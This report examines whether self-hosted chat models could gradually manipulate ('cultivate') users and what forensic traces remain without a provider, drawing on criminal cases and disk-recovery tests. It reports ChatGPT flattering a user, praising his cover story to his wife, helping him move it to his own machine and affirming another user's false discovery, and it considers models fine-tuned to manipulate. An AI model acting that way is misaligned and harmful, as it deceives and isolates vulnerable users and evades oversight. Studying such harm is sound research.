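# Self-hosted open-weight chat models: investigating and preventing AI manipulation when no provider keeps the conversation

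## How a self-hosted chat model works and what cultivation means

A chat model is a program that writes replies to typed messages. Most people use one through a company's website or app, and the company keeps a copy of the conversation. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and a person with a decent home computer can then talk to one for months without involving a company. This is usually harmless, and people have good reasons to want the privacy. But if a model gradually gains someone's trust and steers them towards a harmful act, nobody can ask a provider afterwards what it wrote. How serious this problem is depends on which program saves what, and where.

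The model itself is a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to text. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. For most such models, the developers keep the training data and code private, so the models are not fully open. A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied. The files are modest in size. The four models tested in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) took up between 2.8 and 9.1 gigabytes each.

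A file of weights needs a program called a runner, such as Ollama or llama.cpp, to load it and produce replies. The user types in a client interface, a program that usually looks a lot like ChatGPT. *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025), a forensic study of these programs, treats runners and client interfaces separately because they leave different traces. Some products, such as LM Studio, do both jobs in one window, which makes the distinction easy to miss. When all of this runs on hardware the user controls, the model is self-hosted, or local.

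A user can change a downloaded model's behaviour in two main ways. One is to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. LangChain's documentation page *Chat history* describes it as the message that sets the context for the conversation. Rewriting it takes a minute and doesn't change the weights. The other is fine-tuning, which takes more work. It trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples and produces new weights.

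### One message, step by step

Suppose a user has spent an evening talking to a self-hosted model about a quarrel at work. The user has sent twenty messages and received twenty replies, and now types a twenty-first message.

1. The client interface adds the new message to the history that it has been storing.
2. The interface sends the runner a request containing the model's name and the whole conversation so far: the system prompt, the twenty old messages, the twenty replies and the new message, forty-two items in all. Ollama documents this format for programmers, and each item in the list has a role (who wrote it) and a text. Unless the user changes a setting, Ollama accepts requests only at an address that means "this same computer", so the message does not travel over the internet.
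3. The runner loads the weights into memory if they are not there already, joins the forty-two items into one long text, breaks that text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a reply one token at a time.
4. The runner returns the reply with a timestamp and some token counts. The interface displays the reply and saves it. The next request will contain forty-four items.

The model does not store the conversation, and its weights are the same after a reply as before it. Jeong and colleagues explain that runners generally do not manage the conversation either. The interface keeps the transcript, which goes through the same weights again at every turn, and this makes the model feel to the user like a companion with a good memory.

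The conversation record is wherever the interface keeps it, which may not be the machine that runs the model. Raycast's *Local Models*, a manual page for one such interface, explains how to connect it to Ollama on a home server with a bigger graphics card. An investigator who seizes the server but not the laptop with the interface on it may miss the record.

The stored conversation can also be longer than the text the model worked from. A model has a context window, which limits how much text it can process at once. Ollama gives its default as 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. The user can raise the limit, but a long evening of conversation will exceed the default, and any text that does not fit has no influence on the reply.

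Running a model at home removes the provider, but the software on the machine may still keep copies of a conversation outside the interface's history. Ibrahim and colleagues followed prompts through the local software and found that it copied the text several times. Some copies stayed in memory after the reply, and some programs also wrote the text to disk.

### The same message through a hosted service

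If the user sends message twenty-one to ChatGPT instead, the process is similar, but the company's servers store the history and assemble the request. The provider can then hold several separate things that an investigator might ask for.

The most obvious record is the conversation log. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, chats stay in the account until the user deletes them. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it must keep them longer for security or legal reasons or has already separated them from the account. Temporary chats do not appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety.

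The provider also knows roughly who was typing. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects a user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information, IP address and device identifiers. The policy also allows it to monitor content for misuse and to share data with the authorities in some circumstances.

Then there are safety flags, the marks that automated systems put on conversations that seem to break the rules. These can last a long time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the associated classification scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

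Stored memories are easier to overlook. ChatGPT can save details about a user for later conversations, and according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not automatically delete memories saved from it. Some evidence of the user's relationship with ChatGPT may therefore remain after the chat is deleted.

| | Hosted service | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | On the provider's servers until the user deletes it, then usually up to 30 days more | Wherever the client interface keeps it |
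| Identity | Account, payment and connection details | No account needed; the link to a person is the device |
| Safety flags | Provider creates them and may keep them for years | None, unless the user installs a filter |
| Stored memories | On the provider's servers, separate from the chats | Only if the user adds software that writes them |

Investigators may recover somewhat less from a hosted service than the hosted column suggests. If a user deletes an unflagged chat and the police request it three months later, the provider may have nothing left to give them. The main advantage of a third-party record, a copy held by someone other than the user, is that the user cannot destroy it immediately and may not know how much of it exists.

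### Arrangements in between

Many set-ups are partly hosted and partly local, so whether anyone other than the user ends up with a copy of the conversation depends on the set-up.

A local interface that calls a cloud model is the most misleading case because it looks like self-hosting on the screen. Jeong and colleagues point out that most of these connections are stateless, meaning that the interface stores the history and sends it with each call, and the cloud service typically does not keep it. They conclude that searching the provider's cloud is generally not effective in this case. That seems too pessimistic for at least one large provider, at least for the first month. OpenAI's *Your data* describes abuse-monitoring logs that can include prompts, responses and safety-classifier outputs, which the company keeps for up to 30 days by default. Since every request includes the earlier turns,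 a single logged request from late in a conversation could contain nearly all of it. However, some customers have OpenAI's approval to keep their content out of these logs.

Since September 2025, Ollama has been able to run models on the company's servers as well as on the user's computer, so finding the program on a computer does not establish that the conversations were local. Ollama's *Cloud models* (2025) states that the cloud models behave like regular models. For local use, Ollama's *Privacy Policy* states that the company has no access to prompts or responses. Cloud use requires an account, and Ollama says it processes the text without storing or logging it, keeping only account information and limited usage data. If that is right, the company could confirm that somebody used the service but not what they discussed.

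With a rented server, the user controls the software but somebody else owns the disk. A university computing cluster is much the same. Stanford's *Ollama* guide says that researchers' prompts never leave Stanford's infrastructure, so the prompts are on machines that Stanford runs. Whether a third party has a record of the conversation depends on where the chat interface runs. If it runs on the user's laptop, the server may hold little beyond the runner's logs, but if it runs on the server, the operator could copy the whole history from the disk.

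Cloud backup on a home computer can accidentally give a third party a record of the user's chats. The backup service copies the folder where the interface keeps its history, possibly every night, and an older backup may still contain chats the user has deleted. If the backup is encrypted with a key that only the user holds, no one else can read it.

The last case is a self-hosted agent, a model connected to tools such as web search or a program that writes files. If the agent saves notes about the user and the software adds them to later conversations, the notes work much like ChatGPT's stored memories, except that no third party gets a copy. They are a second local record alongside the chat history. Cultivation depends on continuity, so this arrangement probably deserves the most attention.

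### What cultivation means

Cultivation, a term from espionage, means gradually building a person's trust and dependence to influence what they later do. The US Department of the Interior's *Elicitation & Recruitment* (2020), a counterintelligence brochure for government employees, describes recruitment as the result of careful assessment and "patient cultivation". By the time an intelligence officer makes the offer, known as the pitch, they are fairly confident of the answer.

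*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal, describes the full recruitment cycle. An officer spots a possible recruit, assesses the person's motives and access, develops the relationship, recruits the person, and then handles and trains the new agent until the officer either turns the agent over to a colleague or ends contact. Soviet training seems to have covered similar steps. *What a Declassified KGB Manual Reveals About Recruiting Americans* (ClearanceJobs, 2026) describes a manual that taught officers to identify, assess and recruit Americans. Cultivation is mostly the stage of developing the relationship, although the officer keeps assessing the person throughout.

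Burkett also reprints advice to officers of the OSS, the CIA's wartime predecessor. They should let the other person make any concrete suggestions at first, sound the person out with half-suggestions, and leave themselves a way out in case the person refuses. A transcript of the early meetings would therefore contain no instructions.

His best example is Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985 planning to sell information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin of the KGB paid him and, by Cherkashin's own account, made no threats. He told Ames that the KGB's only concern was Ames's security, then asked how they could protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames wrote out a list of names. Apart from paying Ames, Cherkashin relied entirely on talking to him, so the comparison with a chat model is reasonable.

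A chat model could do hardly any of the spotting in the cycle, because it replies to whoever opens the program and cannot go looking for anyone. A person who publishes a modified model for a particular audience could do the spotting for it. Assessing is much easier, because users volunteer the grudges, money troubles and loneliness that an officer might need months to find out. Developing the relationship in text also looks feasible. Burkett wants recruiters to use six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini (reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment, liking and social proof), and none of them strictly requires a face-to-face meeting. But the process depends on the chat history, so the model has to start over if the user opens a new chat with no memory file.

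The pitch is only words, so a model could produce that too. The analogy is weaker for handling. A model could give advice, rehearse a plan and offer encouragement, but it cannot meet anyone or hand over cash, and an ordinary chat model produces nothing until the user sends a message. An agent with tools has fewer of these limits. Turnover has an odd counterpart when a user switches models mid-chat. The new model receives the old history and continues a relationship that a different model began.

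A model with a strong tendency to flatter, agree and escalate could produce much the same series of messages as an intelligence officer cultivating a source, without having a plan or anything else that should be called a goal. The result could be equally bad for the user, but whether the model has a goal matters quite a lot to anyone trying to explain its behavior. Experiments on actual models are a better guide to that question than the analogy with spies.

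### Where a cultivating model could come from

One possible origin is the developer's own training. Training can give a model a propensity, meaning something it tends to do rather than something it is merely able to do, which the developer may not have intended or noticed. Every downloaded copy would then have the same tendency. Tse and colleagues warn that flaws in a popular base model spread to whatever people build on it, and that a fix helps only those who choose to install it. However, their examples are flaws such as embedded biases and security weaknesses. They leave loss-of-control risks out of their framework, arguing that no substantial evidence shows open release makes these risks worse than proprietary release does.

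Somebody else may instead have fine-tuned the model to manipulate people before the victim downloaded it. This person could train it on examples of patient manipulation and upload the result under a friendly name. Tse and colleagues note that one such modification can reach many users and that the original developer cannot see it happen. They add that fine-tuning the very largest models takes serious computing power and expertise. That requirement offers little protection here, since the models that fit on a home computer are small.

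The third possibility is that a user weakens the model's safeguards by accident, for example by fine-tuning it on old messages or favourite novels to make it a warmer companion. Tse and colleagues cite research in which benign training data had this effect. But the framework gives no evidence that a model with weaker safeguards goes on to cultivate people.

Comparing copies would help tell these apart. If the developer's original download behaves the same way in repeated runs of the same conversation, the developer's training is the likely source. If only one uploader's modified version does, suspicion falls on the uploader. If only the copy on the user's disk does, suspicion falls on the user's fine-tuning. An investigator should read the system prompt first, though, because a few lines of standing instructions could make an unmodified model behave like a recruiter. The interface sends those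 lines with every request, so it will normally have stored them next to the conversation.

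## Real cases and usage figures: hosted chats as evidence, and people who moved to their own machines

Police and prosecutors already use chatbot conversations as evidence. The best-known cases involve hosted services, mostly ChatGPT, and their relevance to self-hosted models depends on where the text came from. Self-hosted models have no equivalent to text that a company handed over, but they have a rough equivalent to text that police took from a suspect's own phone or computer, because a local interface also stores its history on a device.

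Suspects can be very frank with chatbots. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*, thinks they ask such direct questions because they expect the chats to stay confidential. Someone running a model at home has better reason to expect this, so any chats investigators do recover may be even franker.

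### The Palisades fire

The Palisades fire killed 12 people and destroyed thousands of buildings in Los Angeles in January 2025. Prosecutors said Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, lit a small brush fire just after midnight on New Year's Day, and that it smouldered underground for six days until strong winds revived it. The first jury could not agree on a verdict in June 2026, but a second convicted him on 20 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire*. The judge has set sentencing for March 2027.

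The affidavit behind his arrest, written by an agent of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and included in ATF's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), quotes three things Rinderknecht typed to ChatGPT. In July 2024 he asked for a painting of a burning forest, with a crowd of poor people pressing against a gate while the rich laugh and dance on the other side. That November he wrote that he had burned his Bible and felt liberated. At about 12:17 a.m. on the night of the fire, while reporting it to the emergency services, he asked whether you are at fault if your cigarettes start a fire. ChatGPT answered yes and explained why.

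Rinderknecht was recording his phone's screen when he asked the cigarette question, and the three-minute video shows both the question and his emergency calls. The agent believed that he made the recording deliberately, to create evidence of an innocent explanation. The police did not need OpenAI to obtain this exchange, and the
video would also have shown it if he had been using a model running on his own hardware.

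The source of the other two prompts is less clear, and the complaint does not specify it. The agent who told jurors about the image requests had helped retrieve data from Rinderknecht's two phones, according to NewsTimes' *ChatGPT pushed back on LA fire suspect's vision of burning city* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Rinderknecht had refused to give up his passwords and said it would take thousands of years to get into his iPhone. But Associated Press' *Mistrial declared after jury deadlocks in arson trial* lists OpenAI separately from the phone among the sources of the digital records, so the prosecution apparently had material from both. Rinderknecht had used ChatGPT as a diary several times a week, so investigators reviewed thousands of conversations.

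If Rinderknecht had kept his diary on a self-hosted model, investigators would have had only the copy on his device, and he seems to have thought about deleting such copies. The ATF agent testified that Rinderknecht had installed software to wipe his phones remotely. *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (Hayes, 2026) adds that shortly after investigators served a search warrant, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT how to delete all his video messages from iCloud, a request that also became evidence. Someone who asks a local model the same question can delete it along with everything else.

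The prosecution would still have had other evidence without OpenAI's records. The complaint also relies on the phone carrier's location data for the emergency calls, a university's wildfire cameras, two Uber passengers who remembered an angry driver, DNA on a lighter, and Google's records of a music video in which the singer sets things alight. All of this would exist whichever chatbot he used. Third parties also lose records, however. Verizon no longer had its data for that night when the investigation began.

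The two trials offer some hints about how much the chats mattered. In the first, prosecutors emphasized Rinderknecht's anger at the rich, and ten of the twelve jurors wanted to acquit. One of them told the Associated Press that Rinderknecht was "just being human" in his conversations with ChatGPT, and that she often talks to it herself. In the second trial, prosecutors relied less on motive and more on location data and fire science, but they kept the cigarette question and presented it as part of an alibi he was building. Too much else had changed between the trials to conclude that angry chats don't persuade juries. Prosecutors had narrowed the charges, and the Los Angeles Times' *Palisades arson case* (2026) reports that they had new laboratory tests of whether a lighter could ignite the vegetation.

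None of this is evidence that ChatGPT influenced Rinderknecht. In the transcript shown to jurors, it refuses to make some of the images he wanted because they were too violent, and he swears at it. Prosecutors used the chats to show what he was thinking, so his messages mattered most. An investigator looking for cultivation would need both sides of the conversation over months, so losing the records would do much more damage to that investigation.

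### Two cases in Florida

In April 2026 two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, Zamil Limon and Nahida Bristy, disappeared. Prosecutors charged Limon's roommate, Hisham Abugharbieh, with murdering both. He had not entered a plea when the reports described here appeared.

Abugharbieh allegedly asked ChatGPT questions both before and after the disappearance. On 13 April, three days before it, he asked what happens if someone puts a person in a black garbage bag and throws it in a dumpster. ChatGPT replied that this sounded dangerous, and he then asked how anyone would find out. On 15 April, according to CBS News' *College students' killings latest case to rely on ChatGPT as evidence*, he asked about changing a car's identification number and keeping a gun at home without a licence. On 19 April he asked whether his neighbours would hear his gun, and on 23 April he asked what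 "missing endangered adult" means.

The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, reports that police obtained these questions by searching his phone under a warrant. OpenAI's public comments fit that account. Days after the prosecutors' filing, a spokesperson said the company was still looking into the reports, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about how a suspect in the killing* (2026). That would be odd if OpenAI had supplied the questions, although a spokesperson may not know what the legal department has sent.

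Even if the report is right, the phone may have relied on the provider for the conversations. A chat app that is still logged in can fetch old conversations from the company's servers, so an investigator holding an unlocked phone may be reading OpenAI's copy. Accounts of these cases rarely distinguish text already stored on the phone from text it downloaded during the search, and only the stored text helps show what would survive with a self-hosted model.

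The other, clearer Florida case is the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people. OpenAI says it identified an account it believed belonged to the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, and shared it with the police. With a self-hosted model, no company would have had an account to look for.

The log also gave prosecutors and OpenAI a shared record of what ChatGPT told Ikner. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after his prosecutors read the conversations. He alleges that ChatGPT advised Ikner on the gun, the ammunition, and the time and place with the most potential victims. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave information available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. If Ikner had used a local model and wiped the disk, neither prosecutors nor an accused developer would have had a log to support their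 case.

A provider can also help the police find a suspect. Stanford CIS (2025), the university's Center for Internet and Society, discusses a warrant for OpenAI's data on one ChatGPT user whom investigators had linked to sites with child sexual abuse material. The warrant covered whichever account had made certain entries. The police could trace a piece of text to a person because one company held everybody's conversations. Civil-liberties lawyers worry about broader warrants, in which a company must name everyone who typed a given phrase. Self-hosting rules out both kinds of search, because the police must know whose machine to search before they can read a local conversation.

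### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

So far the provider's records have mattered after the event. The argument for hosted models would be stronger if a provider could recognise a dangerous conversation and prevent the harm. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The case is an unusually good test of whether a provider can do this, because OpenAI had noticed the shooter's account beforehand.

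Futurism's *Double Murder Suspect Asked ChatGPT How to Hide Body in Dumpster* reports that the account was flagged in 2025 and that OpenAI never notified the police. The shooting took place in February, so the company had at least a month to do so. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, describes a later *Mother Jones* investigation, which found that Van Rootselaar had talked with ChatGPT about mass violence for months. Families of the victims have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company and its chatbot were complicit.

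The provider had the text and had flagged the account, but no warning reached anyone who could have intervened. A flag falls well short of predicting violence, because a company with hundreds of millions of users will flag many people who are writing fiction, venting or asking on someone else's behalf. Reporting all of them would harm many innocent people. But a user who discusses mass violence for months is a clear case, at least in hindsight.

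In this case, self-hosting would have removed a chance to prevent harm that the provider did not use. It would also have removed the records that let journalists work out what had happened and families go to court, and those records have proved very valuable. The chance to prevent harm will matter more if providers get better at acting on it, and lawsuits like these give them a reason to.

### James, who tried to move ChatGPT into his basement

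In the criminal cases, the users mostly brought their own intentions to the chatbot. The case of James (his middle name), a married father in upstate New York who works in technology, is much closer to cultivation. Gold tells his story in the CNN article *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*, and CNN saw his chat logs.

He had used ChatGPT since its release for ordinary things. In May 2025 he began discussing the nature of AI with it and named it Eu. He regularly gave it files of their old chats so that it could pick up where they had left off, not knowing that OpenAI had expanded its memory. When it recalled earlier conversations without the files, he took this as a sign of sentience. By June he was trying to free a "digital God" from OpenAI by moving it to a computer in his basement.

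ChatGPT helped James at every stage. It told him what hardware to buy and where, and he spent a little under $1,000. It then coached him through the setup as he copied its commands into a Linux system. It was full of praise. When James suggested telling his wife that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa, ChatGPT called this choice "disarming" and said it "buys us time".

This has several features of the recruitment cycle. Praise and intimacy built the relationship, a shared secret set the two of them apart from OpenAI and from his wife, and practical instructions led him to do something he would not otherwise have done. But there is no sign of a plan behind it. James thinks an earlier conversation about sentient AI started a kind of role-play that he did not recognise as role-play. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, told CNN that developers train these systems to give responses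 that people judge to be good. A model trained this way could easily end up helping a man who wants to rescue it.

The influence came entirely from ChatGPT, which James used on OpenAI's servers for the whole nine weeks. He built the computer in the basement as a result of the delusion. He says that what he built was "very slightly cool" but nothing like the conscious companion he had imagined. His case shows that someone under a chatbot's influence may want to move the relationship to a private machine, and that the chatbot may help, but it is not evidence that self-hosted models cause such delusions.

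If an investigator finds an AI companion on a suspect's home server, the relationship may well be older than the server. James's most revealing conversations would have been in his ChatGPT account, where OpenAI might still have had them if he had not deleted them. The files of old chats he had saved to feed back to ChatGPT would have been another copy.

James and Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter with a very similar experience, both came out of it through something outside the conversation. Brooks spent three weeks in the same month convinced that he had invented a new mathematics that could break encryption. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a reality check, and it kept telling him the discovery was real. He finally put the claims to Google's Gemini, whose answer cast doubt on them, and ChatGPT then said that none of it was true. James recovered when he read about Brooks in The New York Times.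 Neither remedy depends on OpenAI keeping a log, so both are available to someone with a self-hosted model. But a user who keeps their companion secret, or who distrusts the companies, has less reason to ask a second chatbot.

### Rebuilding GPT-4o at home

People also move to their own machines because a provider has taken a favourite model away. GPT-4o was a ChatGPT model that many users liked for its warmth. OpenAI withdrew it when GPT-5 came out, then restored it after complaints from paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's user base, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

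Nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-4o, so anyone who wants it on a home computer has to make an imitation. To do this, users can export their old conversations, which contain thousands of examples of how the companion talked, and fine-tune an open-weight model on them.

*How I fine-tuned my own AI companion from scratch* is a self-published guide, with code, by someone who had a companion called Luca on GPT-4o. After GPT-4o became unavailable, the author exported the ChatGPT data, converted it with a script, and used 16,050 conversations to fine-tune Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion weights. The author says Luca "came back 100%".

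This report comes from one person, who judged the result and badly wanted it to succeed. A fairer test would show the author unlabeled replies from the old Luca and the new one. The figure of 16,050 conversations is also a little puzzling, because GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for about 21 months, and that many separate chats would average 25 a day. The figure may count individual exchanges, or it may include chats with other models.

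Still, the guide is good evidence that somebody tried this and was happy with the outcome. People with little programming experience want to do it too. In *Reconstructing GPT-4o-like Assistant*, a forum post from before the final retirement, Giorgi asks how to recover the personality and "memory feel" of a GPT-4o assistant from saved chats. Giorgi had a Linux machine and a much smaller open-weight model, Mistral 7B, but little experience of programming or machine learning. Someone in that position needs a step-by-step guide with working code.

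Neither author reports any harm, and wanting to keep a companion is not a symptom. But these users are of special interest for cultivation because they skip its slowest stage. Unlike a newly downloaded model, which has no information about its user, a model trained on years of that user's own conversations starts with the tone, the pet names and perhaps some of the personal history, and the user already trusts it. If the old model often flattered and agreed with the user, the fine-tuning examples will be full of flattery and agreement too. Experiments are needed to show how such training changes a model's behaviour.

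The move also changes who has the evidence. The exported file records the whole earlier relationship in readable form, and it sits on the user's disk, probably beside a converted copy made for training. It may be the best record of how the relationship began for anyone who later searches that computer. But OpenAI's copy will disappear if the user deletes the account, and everything Luca has written since the move exists only where the author's software has saved it.

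Some users had an easier way to keep GPT-4o. At the time of its announcement, OpenAI still offered the model through its API, so a person could connect a local interface to it, though their messages still went to OpenAI.

### How capable the models that people run at home are

James's basement system disappointed him in 2025. A year later, the Luca guide expressed satisfaction with a model running on a PC. These two users had different hardware and different hopes, so their experiences don't show a trend, but some hardware limits can be worked out.

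The four models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested have between 4 and 14 billion weights. They come in a compressed form that stores each weight in fewer bits and loses a little quality. The largest is a 9.1-gigabyte file. At the same ratio, a 31-billion-weight model like Luca's would need about 20 gigabytes, which leaves a little room for the conversation on a high-end consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Fine-tuning takes more memory than chatting, but the user has to do it only once and could rent a bigger machine for a day.

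Models of this size are well behind the strongest hosted models at difficult technical work, but that gap matters less for cultivation. People became very attached to GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, and it did not need to be good at research mathematics to keep them talking. Brooks believed in his new mathematics even though it was nonsense. A model run at home only has to match the conversation of a hosted model from two years ago. The Luca guide is weak evidence that such a model already does for at least one user.

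A smaller model is more likely to lose track of a long conversation or contradict itself, which may lead the user to doubt it. James was struck that ChatGPT remembered things from earlier chats without being asked. A plain local set-up cannot do this, but someone who has fine-tuned a model on old conversations can probably add a memory file.

### What can be counted

A provider can run a program over its users' conversations and count how many show a particular sign of trouble. OpenAI has done this for mental-health emergencies and estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, according to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). At NPR's figure of 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people a week.

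NPR could not verify the figure, which counts people who show signs of an illness while using ChatGPT. Some of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure does not measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. It might also miss cultivation entirely, because a user whom a model has slowly talked into resenting an employer may not sound manic. The estimate comes from OpenAI, which Brooks and others are suing over this kind of harm, and it depends on where the company set the threshold for a possible sign.

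Despite these faults, the estimate has a numerator and a denominator, and an outsider with access could repeat it. Courts can also force a provider to hand over conversations in bulk. According to *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026), a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give 20 million conversations to lawyers for The New York Times in a copyright case. No one could comply with a similar order for self-hosted models, because nobody has the conversations in one place.

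There are only rough substitutes for usage figures. The most concrete is a count by Ibrahim and colleagues of programs reachable over the internet on 4 July 2026. They found 32,723 copies of Ollama and 1,221 of llama.cpp, and 854 endpoints revealed full details of the model they were running.

The scan's count of 32,723 shows that tens of thousands of installations exist, and the true number is probably far higher. With Ollama's default settings, other computers cannot reach it, so a scan misses ordinary home users who keep those settings. The scan finds machines whose owners opened the program to the network, on purpose or by mistake, and many of these may be company servers, student projects or forgotten experiments. One server may have twenty users or none, so the count does not measure how many people have a self-hosted model.

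| Figure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users (NPR) | Users who show possible signs of mania or psychosis, by OpenAI's estimate | Whether the chatbot contributed, and any influence that does not look like illness |
| 12 patients (Gold) | People whom one San Francisco psychiatrist admitted in 2025 with psychosis that chatbots had partly made worse | Everyone who went elsewhere or never sought help |
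| About 200 members (NPR) | People in the Human Line, the support group that Brooks helped to found, including relatives | Users who still believe what the chatbot told them |
| 32,723 Ollama endpoints (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Copies of one runner that anyone on the internet could reach on one day | Home computers closed to the internet, and what people use the models for |
| Downloads of a model | How many times people fetched the files from one site | Copies passed on by other means, and files that nobody ever opened |

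Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use a model. One enthusiast may download the same model in six compressed versions, while a family or an online community may share a single copy. The counts also don't show what people use the model for, which could be sorting invoices or playing the part of a dead husband.

Most data on how people use open-weight models comes from copies that companies host. OpenRouter, for instance, passes its customers' requests on to many models and can work out how much of the traffic is role-play. This is probably the best available guide to the demand for companions that run on open-weight models. But these customers have chosen to send their messages to somebody else's servers, which the users who care most about privacy are the least likely to do.

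The remaining source is conversations that users donate. James and Brooks both let journalists read their logs, and the Human Line's early members spent much of their time reading transcripts together. A self-hosting user could do the same. Of these sources, only donated logs show the replies turn by turn, so they are the most useful for understanding how the influence works. They can't be used to estimate how common it is, because they come from people who recovered, kept the text and were willing to show it to a stranger. The Human Line's first cases were also a selected group. Etienne Brisson, one of its founders, wrote to about 25 people whose posts he had found on Reddit. About ten answered, and six of their stories involved a death or a hospital stay, but that proportion can't be generalized because Brisson was looking for people in trouble.

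Applying OpenAI's rate of 0.07% to a hypothetical million regular users of self-hosted models gives 700 people, but the rate may not carry over. It could be lower, because people who can install a runner may understand better than most that they are talking to a program, although James worked in technology. It could also be well above ChatGPT's, because some users set up a model precisely because they are attached to a companion. The plausible range runs from a handful of people to many thousands.

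### Why a self-hosted case would be hard to find

Every case of harm described above involved a hosted model. This is roughly what one would expect even if self-hosted models were just as dangerous per user, because ChatGPT has vastly more users and the ways these cases came to light are more likely to reveal harm involving hosted services.

OpenAI pointed the police to Ikner's account. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a company's system had raised a flag, and the families later had someone to sue. Neither could happen with a model on a home computer. Police noticed Rinderknecht and Abugharbieh for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and they could notice a self-hosting user the same way. But they would then have to find the conversations on the disk, read months of them, and suspect that the model's replies had played some part. They would have no pressing reason to look if they already had physical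 evidence, such as a lighter with the suspect's DNA on it.

Suppose that a hundred people had committed a serious act after months of steering by a self-hosted model. If each case had a one per cent chance of becoming public, there would be a better than one-in-three chance that none had. If each had a fifty per cent chance, at least one would almost certainly be public. The less likely cases are to be discovered, the less reassuring it is that none are known, and there are good reasons to think discovery is unlikely for self-hosted models. The lack of known cases is still some evidence that they are not already very common, since even poor detection would turn up a few out of many thousands.

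James's story suggests how the first well-documented self-hosted case might come to light. He kept his logs, realised what had happened to him, and showed the logs to a reporter. A self-hosting user could do the same without a provider's help, but only if they come to see the relationship as a problem and haven't deleted the logs by then.

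## Experiments on recovering conversations from disks and memory

A self-hosting user's logs may be the only record of what a model wrote, so it matters whether deleted chats can be recovered. Researchers can test this by installing the software on a clean machine, chatting with a model, deleting some of the chats and searching the disk or memory for what remains. Depending on the program, they have recovered anywhere from all of the deleted chats to none.

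In all of these tests the examiner had full access to the machine, usually soon after the chats took place, but police often have neither full access nor such early access.

### What the programs save if nobody deletes anything

Jeong and colleagues tested early 2025 versions of six local applications on Windows 11. Ollama is a runner, Chatbox is a client interface, and LM Studio, Msty, Jan and GPT4All do both jobs. The researchers downloaded models, held conversations, uploaded files and deleted things, repeating each action at least 50 times per application and varying the order. After each action, they checked which files the program had created, changed or removed.

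The researchers' tool, LangurTrace, read every chat that the user had not deleted. Chatbox stores settings and conversations together in one text file, Msty uses a database, and LM Studio writes a separate file for each conversation. Chatbox also saves the system prompt and labels each reply with the time and the model that produced it, so the file would show when a user switched models halfway through a relationship.

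Ollama leaves storing conversations to the interface, but its server log records the time of each request, how long the reply took and whether the request succeeded. The log doesn't normally include the text. If it goes back far enough, it could still show that somebody chatted with a model every night for months, even if the conversations are gone.

In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) ran a smaller test on three runners, each on both Windows and Linux. He gave each one the same ten prompts, shut the machine down normally and searched a copy of its disk. The prompts included "How to make cake?" and a request for a short program, and some contained a made-up keyword that would be easy to search for.

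LM Studio's files contained all ten prompts and all ten replies, with timestamps. When Murtuza typed the prompts into Ollama's command line, Ollama saved them in a history file but kept none of the replies. Prompts sent to Ollama from another program did not appear in that file. The third runner, llama.cpp, keeps no history of its own. The operating system's list of past commands preserved a prompt if the user typed it as part of the command that started llama.cpp, but Murtuza found nothing on the disk when the user started the program first and then chatted with it.

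Most people who use Ollama or llama.cpp for long conversations probably use a separate interface that saves both sides of the conversation. But someone who chats at Ollama's command line leaves a record of only one side, and how much that matters depends on what the investigator wants to know.

The user's half of a conversation can be very useful to a prosecutor trying to prove what the user intended. If the history file contains the line "OK, I won't tell my sister," that is evidence of concealment whoever had the idea. But an investigator trying to find out whether the model cultivated the user needs to know who had the idea, and the line doesn't show that. The model may have suggested keeping the secret, or it may have advised the user to talk to the sister.

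In one real case, James invented a cover story for his wife and ChatGPT praised it. Someone who read only his messages would never learn of the praise. An investigator also could not recover the missing replies by giving the same prompts to the same model. The software that runs a model normally chooses words with some randomness, so the new replies would differ from the ones the user was answering.

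### What remains after the user deletes a chat

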